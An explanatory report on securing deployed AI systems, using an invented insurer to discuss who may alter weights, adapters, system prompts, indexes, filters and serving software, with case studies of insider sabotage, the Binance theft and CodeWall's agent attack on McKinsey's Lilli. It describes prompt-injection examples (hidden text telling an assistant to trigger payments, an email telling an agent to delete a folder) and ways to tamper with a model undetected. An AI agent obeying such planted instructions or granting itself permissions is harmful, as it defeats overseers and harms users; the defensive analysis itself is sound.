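# Access control and intrusion detection for deployed AI systems: who may alter a model and how alerts are escalated

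## What can be changed in a deployed AI system, and by whom

Access control and intrusion detection are two old branches of computer security. Access control means setting and enforcing rules about which people or programs may read, use or change something. Intrusion detection means watching logs, networks and behaviour for signs of unauthorised access or change. Organisations now apply both to deployed AI systems, which staff or customers already rely on. AI adds a further difficulty because a very small change can alter the answers every user gets, and those answers may still look normal.

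The example in this section is an invented insurer that hosts its own claims assistant. The assistant answers typed questions from staff and policyholders, looks up claim records, drafts letters and proposes payments. It runs on a language model with 70 billion parameters, the learned numbers also known as model weights. Each takes two bytes, so the weights fill 140 GB of disk. The insurer also keeps one system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message) and one index of documents, mostly policy wordings and claims-handling rules. Twelve engineers and three administrators work on the system, along with two AI coding agents, which are language-model programs that write code and run commands with little supervision. An outside supplier, here called the provider, trained the model and ships new versions of it. The insurer is called the deployer because it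 puts the system to use.

### The parts

Anyone who can write to the weights can change anything about what the model does. Further training on a small set of chosen examples might make the assistant undervalue water-damage claims, or do so only when the question contains a certain phrase. The file would still hold 70 billion numbers and take up 140 GB, and no engineer could tell by reading the numbers how the model's behavior had changed.

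Engineers often adapt a model by training a small add-on that the software combines with the model's weights. In one common kind, the low-rank adapter, a large matrix of weights W becomes W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it holds about 67 million numbers. If B is 8,192 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,192, together they hold 262,144, or 0.4% as many, which can still be enough to change the model's behaviour a great deal. Because the original weight file stays the same, someone who checks only that file will not detect the change.

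A 4-kilobyte system prompt would be smaller still, at one thirty-five-millionth the size of the weights, yet one added sentence ("treat claims without a photograph as incomplete") affects every new conversation. This is probably the easiest alteration to understand after the fact, because anyone who opens the file can read it. Policyholders can't open the file, so they see only that the assistant now requires photographs.

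Changes to the document index affect fewer answers. When a question comes in, the software searches the index and pastes the best-matching passages into the prompt, so a false passage about flood cover affects flood questions and little else. A passage can also carry instructions. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a product review page with hidden text telling an assistant that the user has authorised a tip and that it should call the payment tool. Anyone can read a planted passage, but it is hard to find among thousands of other documents. If the insurer indexes the repair invoices that claimants upload, someone can plant a passage without a staff account.

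Safety filters are separate checks, often small models themselves, that score each question or answer and block any that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 makes no difference in most ordinary use. The change comes to light only if someone notices an answer that the filter should have blocked.

Tool permissions set which actions the assistant can take outside the conversation. If someone lets it issue payments as well as propose them, its replies are worded the same way, but a mistake or a planted instruction now costs money. The change is visible in the configuration file, and the payment system keeps its own records, so an accountant may notice it before an engineer does.

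A deployed system also has settings that can be changed, such as how much randomness goes into the choice of words, how many passages the search returns, and how long an answer may run. In a discussion draft, NIST (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that "minor configuration changes could significantly alter model behavior". The warning is about predictive systems, which score or forecast, but it applies at least as well to a chat assistant. Particular care is needed with the label that determines which version of the model the software fetches from the model registry, the store from which approved versions go into service. Pointing that label at last year's version replaces the whole 140 GB model without altering any file in the store.

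The remaining layer is the software that loads and runs the model, which consists of the serving program, the libraries it depends on, and the container or virtual machine around it. Anyone who controls this layer effectively controls all the others. An altered serving program can add a line to the prompt after the approved text has loaded, or rewrite an answer before it reaches the user, even if the weights, stored prompt and index are exactly as the insurer approved them. Zhang and colleagues list tampering with the runtime environment under "live model poisoning", along with compromised updates and compromised registries, and put poisoned documents in a separate category. Their paper is a position paper arguing for better monitoring, so its fourteen threat categories are useful as a checklist but don't show how often each threat occurs.

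### The people and programs

Anyone who wants to change these parts must pass two checks. Authentication establishes who is making the request, by a password, a hardware key or, for a program, a secret credential. Authorisation determines what that person or program may do. One of the insurer's administrators authenticates by logging in with her hardware key, but she can overwrite the weights only if she is also authorised to do so.

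Neither check stops a well-meaning employee who skips review. An engineer sees the assistant quoting the wrong excess on a motor policy, corrects the system prompt on a Friday evening and tells nobody. He has permission to edit the file, so both checks pass, and he may well have introduced a second error while fixing the first. (xAI blamed unapproved prompt edits when its chatbot Grok misbehaved in 2025.)

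A malicious insider holds the same permissions and means harm. A commonly cited case is from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In October 2024 the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. It also said that its commercial operations and large language models were not affected. Social media posts had put the damage in the tens of millions of dollars, across 8,000 graphics processors, which ByteDance called "seriously exaggerated" (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). ByteDance then sued him for 8 million yuan, about US$1.1 million. In an internal notice, the company accused him of tampering with code because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, according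 to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*. He repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the company's investigations.

By October 2026, Tian Keyu, an intern fired by ByteDance, was admitting to part of the sabotage. He told a podcast that he had stalled a fellow intern's jobs about five times over some ten days, using a program GPT had helped him write, because that intern had been stopping other people's work. In a signed document, three former colleagues allege that he interfered with two projects for four months, and that the team spent months looking for faults in hardware, data and code. They say the team discovered the cause by chance on 30 July 2024, when it found that someone had altered the data-loading code of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, on one machine. The login records showed that only one person besides the machine's owner had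 accessed it. *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives both accounts. A first court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the claim for 8 million, and ByteDance has appealed. The court also made him forfeit his wages, according to Bloomberg, which read the ruling and whose account Phoenix relayed in *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026).

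Both sides now agree that he interfered, but they disagree about how much. He disrupted training rather than a deployed model, which limits what deployers can learn from the case. Still, if the colleagues are right about the PyTorch code, the damage was in the software layer, and people mistook it for ordinary faults for weeks.

*北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a second Chinese case, in which an engineer deleted data from a server cluster he was no longer allowed to use. His company had moved his department's data to a new cluster and told staff that they no longer had permission to use the old one. It seems the company did not also disable his access. On 3 September 2024 he entered the old cluster with a login he had used before, ordered the deletion of another department's folder, and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours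 before operations staff traced it to his computer and stopped it. It affected about 89 terabytes, including 3D-generation models and their training data. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and his appeal failed in June 2026. A one-line change to a system prompt could go unnoticed for much longer than a deletion of this size.

Outside intruders often get in with a stolen password or through an unpatched server. They may then look just like insiders, because the logs record permitted actions by a legitimate account.

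The risk from the supplier's employees is harder for the insurer to assess, because it did not hire them, can't see their logs, and expects them to send large opaque files that replace the model. An employee who tampers with a version before it ships doesn't need to break into the insurer's network, because the insurer will install the file itself.

An AI coding agent with write permission can do damage without bad intent, by misreading a task or acting on text that somebody else has planted. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an agent searches a mailbox and gets back a message containing a notice that the search failed and a request to delete the "Project" folder to clear the cache. An outsider who can send an email may therefore be able to use whatever authorisation the agent has. That is one reason to give each agent a service identity, an account that belongs to a program rather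 than a person. If a coding agent works under an engineer's login, nobody can tell from a log entry alone whether the engineer, the agent or an intruder made the edit.

Suppose that at 2:10 a.m. a monitoring program reports that an administrator's account has written to the model registry from an unfamiliar address. This report is an alert, a notice from a program or a person that something may be wrong. The cause may be harmless, since the administrator could be travelling. But when the engineer on duty phones her, she says she has been asleep since eleven. The insurer now has an incident, an event that it confirms as a breach of security or safety or decides to treat as one. The engineer may not have the authority to take the claims assistant offline, and would then escalate the incident, which means passing it within a set time to someone who does.

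### Altering, stealing and using without permission

An intruder can cause harm without altering the insurer's system. They can copy the model, which leaves the original working as before and causes its users no direct loss. In a case of this sort, the US Department of Justice obtained a conviction against a former Google engineer for economic espionage and the theft of confidential AI technology. An intruder can also use the system without permission, for instance by borrowing a colleague's login to look up a neighbour's claim. This harms the neighbour but leaves the model unchanged and in place.

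Altering part of the system requires permission to write to it, copying it requires only permission to read it, and unauthorised use requires only the ability to send the assistant a question. An insurer that guards its weights closely against copying may therefore have done nothing to restrict who can edit the system prompt. Copying the weights also leaves a larger trace than changing the prompt. Sending 140 GB of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes almost 19 minutes, while a new system prompt is only a few kilobytes.

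NIST points out that leaked information about a model can help attackers build more sophisticated attacks on it. A thief with a full copy can also practice attacks on it in private for as long as they like.

### Two official documents and their standing

The official guidance that best fits the insurer is NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). Seven agencies wrote it in April of that year: the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is meant for organisations that run an externally developed AI system on their own premises or in a private cloud. It does not cover companies that only use a chatbot running on the provider's machines. The guidance has no legal force, and the agencies expect readers to adapt it to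 their own circumstances.

The agencies do address alteration, telling deployers among other things to monitor the model's architecture and settings for unauthorised changes and to keep models, parameters and configurations under version control. But in their conclusion, they say weights matter so much because of what it costs to produce them, which is a reason to fear theft. An insurer might well worry more about an altered model that rejects valid claims. The agencies also do not separately address AI agents that have their own permissions.

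NIST's project covers agents, but it is unfinished. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy safeguards, or "controls", that US federal agencies have to work from and many companies choose to. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of technology. *COSAiS Use Cases*, also from NIST, explains that an overlay's writers select controls, modify or supplement them, and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. NIST plans overlays for five uses of AI, including generative assistants, predictive systems, and agents working alone or in groups. NIST says companies may use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as suit them.

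On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The older documents keep their original wording.

NIST has fallen behind its timetable. It first planned to release a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it instead released an annotated outline for discussion and postponed the first drafts to the third fiscal quarter, April to June. When NIST updated the project page on 20 October, the page still listed only that outline and a concept paper from August 2025. The January plan is to finish the whole series in 2027, if resources allow.

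In the outline, NIST applies least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the permissions its task needs, to AI agents as well as to people. It also suggests separate identities for the programs that train, run and monitor a model. Before using the overlay, an organisation needs a working security programme and the catalogue's baseline for moderate-impact systems. The outline covers only predictive AI, whereas the insurer's assistant generates text and belongs under a later volume, NISTIR 8605B. In the meantime, the insurer can use the outline's definition of configuration, which includes infrastructure, the AI software stack, data pipelines and the model's own configuration files, but it will have to add the system prompt.

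## Deciding who may change each part

Once an organisation has listed the parts of its AI system, it can use a permission table to set out who may change each one. The table has a row for each part and a column for each role. The insurer's table has eight rows, from the weights to the serving software, and each cell holds up to four permissions.

Permission to read a part allows a person to open it and usually to copy it. Permission to propose allows a person to write a candidate change in a place where it has no effect on the running system. Permission to approve allows a person to accept that candidate for use, and permission to deploy allows a person to put it into service, which is the first step policyholders could notice.

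The engineers, administrators, coding agents and provider each get a column. The insurer adds two claims managers, because few engineers know whether a claim without a photograph is incomplete under a given policy. Three programs also need columns: a training pipeline that produces adapters, the serving program, and a monitoring program that reads logs and compares the running system with the approved one.

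### The insurer's table

R stands for read, P for propose, A for approve and D for deploy.

| Part | Engineers (12) | Administrators (3) | Claims managers (2) | Coding agents (2) | Provider | Training pipeline | Serving program | Monitoring program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A | R, D | – | – | P | R | R | R |
| Adapters | R, P, A | R, D | – | – | – | P | R | R |
| System prompt | R, P | R, D | R, P, A | R, P | – | – | R | R |
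| Document index | R, P | R, D | R, P, A | R | – | – | R | R |
| Safety filters | R, P, A | R, D | – | R | – | – | R | R |
| Tool permissions | R, P | R, D | R, A | R | – | – | R | R |
| Settings and version label | R, P, A | R, D | – | R, P | – | – | R | R |
| Serving software | R, P, A | R, D | – | R, P | – | – | R | R |

Engineers approve new weights but can't read the file. If they could, a thief with an engineer's password could copy it. The engineers judge a new version by asking a test copy questions. Claims managers approve changes to tool permissions because they are responsible for the payments.

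The coding agents may read the safety filters but not propose changes to them. This is a judgement call, since an agent could probably write a good threshold change. But the insurer alters its thresholds perhaps twice a year, so the agent would save little work, and an engineer who reviews forty agent proposals a week might approve a threshold change without checking it carefully.

The insurer decides whether each of eight roles has each of four permissions on each of eight parts. That makes 256 yes-or-no decisions, and it has answered yes to 71. If it decided separately for each of the 23 people, agents, programs and suppliers involved, it would face 736 decisions, plus 32 more for each new hire.

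Suppose that before the table, all the engineers, administrators and coding agents, 17 accounts in total, could edit the live system prompt. If each account had a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.98^17, or about 29%. With only the three administrators able to deploy, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98^3, or about 6%. The 2% is invented. The calculation also treats thefts as independent, which is optimistic because intruders often use one account to reach the next.

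Three controls in SP 800-53, the US catalogue of safeguards, cover this work. AC-6, least privilege, is why most cells in the table are short or empty. AC-5, separation of duties, divides a sensitive job so that no one person can do it alone. AC-3, access enforcement, requires the system to apply the permissions the organisation has approved. The table does not satisfy any part of AC-3 until somebody configures the registry, databases and servers to match it.

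In its January 2026 outline for predictive AI, NIST gives AI-specific guidance on AC-6 (least privilege), lists AC-3 (access enforcement) as a control it may add, and leaves out AC-5 (separation of duties). We can infer little from the omission, because the list is unfinished and AC-5 is already in the moderate baseline that NIST assumes.

### Roles and attributes

The table is an example of role-based access control, in which permissions belong to a role and people get them by holding it. Under one of its rules, an administrator may deploy an approved change to the system prompt. When the insurer hires a fourth administrator, it gives her the role and she gets all of the role's permissions at once.

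Attribute-based access control also uses facts about the person, the part, the device and the time. The corresponding rule might be: "An administrator may deploy a change to the system prompt if she neither proposed nor approved it, she is using a registered administrator's computer, and the approval is less than 72 hours old."

When somebody uses a sleeping administrator's account from an unfamiliar address at 2:10 a.m., the role rule allows the request because the account has the right role. The attribute rule blocks it because the computer is not on the register, so the thief would also need to take over the administrator's own machine.

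In their joint guidance, NSA and its partner agencies recommend role-based control "or preferably" attribute-based control where feasible. They don't explain the preference, but it is probably for the reason given above, that a role stays the same when a thief uses it, but the device, location and history of the change may differ. Attributes also deal with a gap in the insurer's table, which lets engineers both propose and approve changes to the serving software. A rule based only on roles would let an engineer approve her own change, so the system also has to check that the proposer and approver are different people.

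"Where feasible" is a fair qualification. The example rule has four conditions, and the system allows the deployment in only one of their 16 true-or-false combinations. Somebody has to keep every fact behind those conditions up to date. If the register of computers is out of date, an administrator with a new laptop can't deploy an urgent fix, or someone who has kept an old laptop can still deploy changes. An auditor's simplest question, who can change this, also becomes harder to answer because the answer depends on circumstances. A firm the size of the insurer could reasonably use plain roles for reading and proposing, and add attributes only to the 16 approve and deploy permissions.

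### Keeping duties and accounts apart

No column of the table contains both an A and a D, so neither an administrator nor a claims manager can change the system prompt alone. The administrator needs a claims manager to approve the change, and the claims manager needs an administrator to deploy it. Two-person control, the rule that a sensitive action needs a second authorised person's approval, applies the same idea to a single change. This can be awkward in a small team: if one of the two claims managers is on holiday, the other can't approve her own correction to the flood rules, so the insurer has to name a deputy or let the correction wait.

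The three administrators remain the weak point. They can log in to the servers to repair them, and from there each could change anything without using the release tool or getting the required approvals. This is a reason to keep their number small and to guard their accounts more closely than anyone else's.

The NSA advises deployers to distinguish users from administrators and to require privileged access workstations for administrative work. In practice, each administrator has two accounts and two computers. She uses one account and computer for email and browsing, and the others only for managing the system. The deployer blocks email and most websites on the management computer. If she opens a malicious attachment, the attacker gets the everyday computer, which can't reach the model registry.

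The agencies also call for phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, a login with at least two kinds of proof that a fake website can't capture and reuse. A six-digit code from a phone doesn't qualify, because if an administrator types it into a convincing copy of the login page, the attacker can enter it on the real page within seconds. A hardware key signs a one-off challenge together with the address of the site that asked for it, so the real site rejects a signature made for the fake address. But the key doesn't protect an administrator whose computer is already infected, because the attacker can wait until she has logged in and then use her session.

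Permissions also go out of date. NIST expects that people and programs will need different access over an AI system's life, so the insurer has to compare the table periodically with the permissions actually in place. Every three months, for example, it could export the list of accounts from the registry, the databases, the servers and the payment system, and have someone who isn't an administrator check it against the table. With reviews 13 weeks apart, a permission that should have been removed stays in place for about six and a half weeks on average before the next review.

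That is too slow for people who leave. The insurer should close a leaver's accounts on the day she goes, and remove old permissions on the day someone changes jobs within the company. It should also change any program's password that the leaver knew, which is easy to forget. NSA's guidance covers leavers only by referring to a separate US goal on revoking departing employees' credentials. The Chinese engineer who deleted another department's data still worked for his company, which had the rule but apparently didn't enforce it.

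### Programs and agents with their own identities

NIST suggests giving the programs that train, run and monitor a model separate, unshared identities, and restricting each service account to specific datasets, model files and computing resources.

If the insurer ignores this and runs all three programs under one account, that account needs every permission that any of them needs, including the training pipeline's permission to propose adapters and its access to old claims used as training examples. The serving program is the most likely of the three to be compromised because it handles text from strangers all day. An attacker who took it over would also get the pipeline's permissions. The logs would record all three programs under the same name, and if the engineer on duty at night revoked the stolen credential, she would stop the monitoring as well as the assistant.

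With separate accounts, the serving program can read the parts it needs but not change them. It still has to record conversations somewhere, but that doesn't require permission to change its own prompt.

The two coding agents need more freedom, since the insurer uses them to write code. Each gets its own service identity and a test environment without customer data. They may propose a fix to the serving software, a new value for a setting or clearer wording for the system prompt. They may not approve or deploy anything, and they may not edit the access rules, because an agent that could edit those rules could grant itself the other permissions.

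The insurer shouldn't let one agent approve the other's proposals either. Approval is useful because a reviewer might catch what the proposer missed. Two agents built on the same model are likely to miss the same things, and if an instruction planted in a file misleads one, it may well mislead the other. An agent can still comment on a proposal, as long as its comment doesn't count as approval.

If an engineer tells an agent to make a change and then approves the agent's proposal, the log shows two identities even though one person decided everything. The system should therefore record who gave the agent the task and reject that person's approval, just as it would reject a proposer's approval of their own change.

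How much an intruder gains by hijacking a tool depends on whose permissions the tool uses. If the tool acts under its own account, anyone who can instruct it can in effect use its permissions as well as their own. For example, a deployment helper that all twelve of the insurer's engineers can instruct would give each of them the power to deploy. If the system instead checks each request against the permissions of both the tool and the person instructing it, the tool can do only what both may do, and an intruder with an engineer's stolen account gains no permission that the engineer lacked.

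An internal AI tool played a part in the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the attack, drawing on the company's incident report. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool he found through a search engine. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with.

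In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. They posed as a fictitious company, interviewed him several times, including on a video call with its supposed chief executive, and had him download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used the compromised computer and the AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' systems, a step Reuters also reports in The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. They moved 233 million units of the currency XRP out of five wallets in four minutes and then took other currencies.

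Constantin doesn't explain how the AI tool gave the attackers control of the developers' systems. It may have acted under an account with wide permissions, as in the U ∪ T case, or the attackers may have used it only to find a weakness. Either way, they used the tool to gain control of machines beyond the one they started from, and no one has reported that they altered an AI model.

The signing service matters too. In its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, Binance said it had found no evidence that the wallets' private keys had leaked. Its initial finding was that an attacker had used an engineer's compromised laptop to get into a service container, a packaged program with its own environment, and submit withdrawals from there. The attacker apparently didn't need to steal the keys, because a program allowed to use them accepted the requests. According to Cabral (2026), in *Binance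 says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*, Binance later rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials connected with the affected engineers.

Official advice on agents' identities is still at an early stage. On 5 February 2026 NIST's cybersecurity centre published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It asks industry and government how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that can enter company systems and act with little supervision (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). NIST proposes to test existing methods in its laboratories with commercially available products and then publish a practical guide, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Shaping the future of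 AI security*. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a November conference talk by one of the paper's authors.

One of those responses, from the company Project Navi, deals specifically with coding agents. It proposes separate containers for the agent, which the design treats as untrusted, a hardened "broker", and a privileged "runner". At the insurer, the agent would hold no passwords. It would request actions from the broker, a person would authorise the sensitive ones, and only the runner would have the permissions to carry actions out. The proposal has no official standing, but it fits the insurer's rule that agents propose and others decide.

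### When there is another way to write

A permission table covers only the ways of changing a part that its makers thought of. Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform, may have had a way that its makers did not anticipate. More than 40,000 staff have access to Lilli, which answers questions from the firm's documents and analyses files.

The claim comes from CodeWall, a security start-up whose founder told the Financial Times that he was its only employee (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*). In CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, he describes pointing an autonomous AI agent at Lilli on 28 February 2026 without giving it a login. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which a program accepts requests from other programs, and 22 of them did not require authentication.

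One of the 22 wrote users' searches to a database. A request to it contained field names and values, for example a field called "query" with the value "flood cover". CodeWall says that Lilli's software made sure the database treated the values as data, but pasted the field names straight into its commands. An outsider could therefore write part of a command where a field name belonged, and the database would run it. This flaw, called SQL injection, is one of the oldest in web software. By CodeWall's account, the agent made fifteen attempts, learning more from each error message, and had "full read and write access" to the production database within two hours.

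CodeWall reports that the database held 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts, and Lilli's system prompts. An attacker could have rewritten the prompts with one database command, without releasing any new software. CodeWall does not say that it changed any of them. Among its findings beyond the database, it lists "95 configs across 12 model types", which it describes as prompts and model configurations. It doesn't say how many of those an attacker could have overwritten.

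McKinsey has confirmed much less. In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), the firm acknowledges a vulnerability, says it fixed the problem within hours, and reports that an investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. The statement doesn't mention system prompts, write access or the number of open endpoints. CodeWall also counted 728,000 files, but a person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the files themselves sat in separate storage and were "never at risk".

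The security analyst Edward Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up* (2026), finds the flaw credible but its extent unproven. CodeWall published no screenshots and none of the requests its agent sent. Kiledjian also says it doesn't clearly distinguish between what an attacker could have reached, what the agent opened, and what it copied out. The two companies could both be telling the truth, since CodeWall emphasizes the data within reach and McKinsey the data that someone accessed. Kiledjian considers CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail" too broad, because a database can record every change if its owners turn that on. CodeWall also has a commercial interest in the story, since it sells such automated attacks as a testing service, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*.

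If CodeWall is right, an anonymous visitor could have changed Lilli's system prompts even if McKinsey's permission table had forbidden it, because the database accepted commands from Lilli's software and the software hadn't checked who was behind them. The fault in that case would be in the enforcement (AC-3) rather than the table, but users would still get the altered answers.

The public evidence doesn't establish that anyone had write access to Lilli's prompts, so the case only weakly supports the claim that role tables fail in this way. But the general point doesn't depend on this case. D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that if prompts are ordinary entries in an application's database, anyone who can write to that database can change the model's behaviour without a software release. D'Angelo's company also sells AI security tools, but this conclusion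 follows from where the prompts are stored.

For each row of its table, the insurer should list every route by which a change could reach the running system. The system prompt might have five: the release tool, the database account that the chat software uses, the database administrator's console, a restored backup, and a direct login to the server. The table covers only the release tool, so the insurer has to close each of the other routes or limit it to people with permission to deploy.

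The chat software's database account is the one most like Lilli's. It has to write to the table of conversations, but it only has to read the prompt. If the insurer gives it only those permissions, an attacker who exploits an injection flaw could not use that account to rewrite the prompt. The flaw would still be serious, because the attacker could read the prompt and read or falsify conversations.

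The same exercise reveals a mistake in the document index row. Policyholders have no column, but if the software indexes their repair invoices automatically, they effectively have the D that the insurer meant to give only to three administrators. The insurer could put the invoices in a separate index and let the assistant search only those for the claim in question, which would at least keep one claimant's text out of answers about another's claim.

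The access rules need a row as well, since they are usually a file or a database entry that somebody can edit. Anyone who can edit them can grant any permission in the table, including to themselves, so nobody should approve a change to their own access.

### Unauthorised use through a supplier

In April 2026 a group of outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation. The AI company Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies because of its skill at finding security flaws. No report suggests that the group also changed the model's weights or instructions.

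A few members of a private Discord group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day of its public announcement, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One of them was an Anthropic contractor, or worked for one, and so had some legitimate access. The group then guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. As of 23 April the group was still using the model, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

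If that account is right, the contractor had more access than the job required, and security depended partly on others not knowing the address. An address that follows a pattern is easy to guess, so an authorisation check should stop anyone who guesses it. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies, and that a leak was "bound to happen".

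The insurer's table would not have covered this, because it lists who may read the system's parts and who may propose, approve or deploy changes to them, and the Discord group only asked the model questions. The insurer also needs a simpler list of who may use the assistant, including the test copy that engineers question before they approve new weights. Test copies often have weaker logins than the live system, and this one can look up claims if someone has connected it to real records.

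The provider's column needs the same attention because its single P, for proposing new weights, covers an unknown number of the provider's employees and contractors. The insurer can't manage their accounts, but it can ask the provider for named individuals instead of a shared login, let them deliver files to only one folder, and set their access to expire after each delivery.

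## Approving and releasing a change

The insurer's permission table specifies who may propose, approve and deploy a change. To decide whether a particular change is a good one, an organisation also needs a change procedure, which is a fixed set of steps between proposal and deployment.

The full US catalogue, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, has three controls for changing a system. Under CM-3 (configuration change control), an organisation reviews each proposed change, approves or rejects it, and records the decision. Under CM-4 (impact analyses), it works out how the change could affect security and privacy before anyone makes it. Under CM-5 (access restrictions for change), it lets only qualified and authorised people make changes. NIST revised parts of the catalogue in August 2025 but did not change these three controls.

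### One sentence in the system prompt

Suppose the engineer who corrected the motor excess on a Friday evening had followed a procedure. The excess, which is the part of a claim that the customer pays, was £350, plus £200 if the driver was under 25. The assistant was leaving out the £200, so he wanted to add a sentence to the system prompt: "If the driver is under 25, add £200 to the excess."

He opens a request, writes down his reason, and attaches three conversations in which the assistant gave the wrong figure. Reviewers can check the sentence against a reason this specific, whereas "Improve motor answers" would fit almost any edit, including a malicious one.

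Next he does the impact analysis, which means listing what else the sentence could affect. The assistant follows the same prompt when it proposes payments, and for those it takes the excess from the claim record, which already includes the extra £200. With the new sentence it would deduct £750 instead of £550, and a young driver with £2,000 of damage would get £1,250 instead of £1,450. The fault is that the assistant looks in the policy wording when a customer asks about the excess, so he changes his sentence to "Take the excess from the claim record, not from the policy wording."

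In its January 2026 outline, NIST asks for this analysis even for minor changes, which could introduce bias, make the outputs less accurate or cause drift, a gradual shift in how the model behaves. The analysis should also cover the infrastructure, the software libraries and the data pipeline. NIST doesn't explain why small changes can matter, but for a chat assistant the reason is fairly clear. In ordinary software, an engineer can usually trace which parts of a program use a given setting, but a language model processes its whole prompt for every answer, so nobody can list in advance the answers that a new sentence will change. Adjusting a setting to save money can also do harm. If the insurer cuts the number of passages that the search returns from six to five, the assistant no longer receives the sixth-ranked passage, which for flood questions might be the list of exclusions.

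The request then goes to a named owner, the claims manager responsible for motor policies. If it went to both claims managers, each might leave it to the other. An optional addition to CM-3 has software notify the approvers, flag overdue requests, and block the change until they approve it. The insurer gives its owners two working days to decide.

Once the claims manager is happy with the wording, the engineer runs the old and new prompts on a test copy of the assistant. He uses 400 stored questions for which the claims managers have agreed the right answers. Forty are about motor excesses, and he expects some of those answers to change. The other 360 are there to catch unexpected effects. If the new sentence makes one answer in 100 wrong, the chance that the test misses the problem is 0.99^400, or about 2%. If it makes one in 1,000 wrong, the chance is 67%. Both figures assume that the stored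 questions resemble what policyholders ask, which is optimistic.

The engineer saves the tested text as a commit, an entry in the version history that records what changed and who changed it. He also adds a digital signature, a cryptographic mark that lets anyone check that the holder of his key approved this text and that nobody has altered it since. Model files need signatures too. The claims manager's approval applies only to the exact text of that commit, so the engineer needs a new approval if he changes even a comma. Otherwise, someone could get a harmless sentence approved and then replace it with another.

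Before giving the second approval and deploying the commit, an administrator checks that the text is the one the claims manager approved, that the tests passed, and that the previous version is ready to restore. She doesn't need to understand motor insurance to do this. She deploys on a Tuesday morning, within the insurer's change window. NIST's discussion of CM-5 mentions change windows, which are the only times when anyone may make changes. The insurer's window closes each Thursday afternoon so that the people who understand a change will be at work if it goes wrong.

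For the first day, only 5% of new conversations use the new prompt, or 300 of the 6,000 the assistant handles daily. A fault that affects 2% of conversations would reach six people that day instead of 120. This staged release can still miss a rare fault. One that affects one conversation in 1,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing among the 300.

The administrator has also prepared a rollback, a return to the last version known to be good. The catalogue tells organisations to keep earlier configurations for this purpose. Restoring a 4-kilobyte prompt takes seconds, but an older prompt may not suit the current model. The insurer therefore stores the prompt, the settings and the model's version label together, and the administrator tries restoring them on the test copy before the release. A rollback can't recall letters that the assistant drafted and staff have already sent. The insurer can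 find those letters only if it has recorded which version of the prompt each conversation used.

The release tool writes the log entry as the work proceeds, so nobody has to remember to do it. The entry holds the reason for the change, the impact analysis, the text before and after, the test results, the names of the proposer and both approvers, and the time of each stage. If wrong answers begin on a Tuesday, an investigator can look up what changed that day. NIST lets each organisation decide how long to keep these records. An insurer might reasonably keep them for as long as a customer can dispute a claim.

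### What a second person adds

The procedure above doesn't cover the administrators' direct logins to the servers. The insurer could control these logins with a method Anthropic has described for protecting model weights and certain code repositories, mainly from theft.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), any employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification, and get authorisation from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. At the insurer, an administrator who needs to repair a server would log in with her key, give "disk full on server 4" as the reason, and wait for a second administrator to approve 30 minutes of access.

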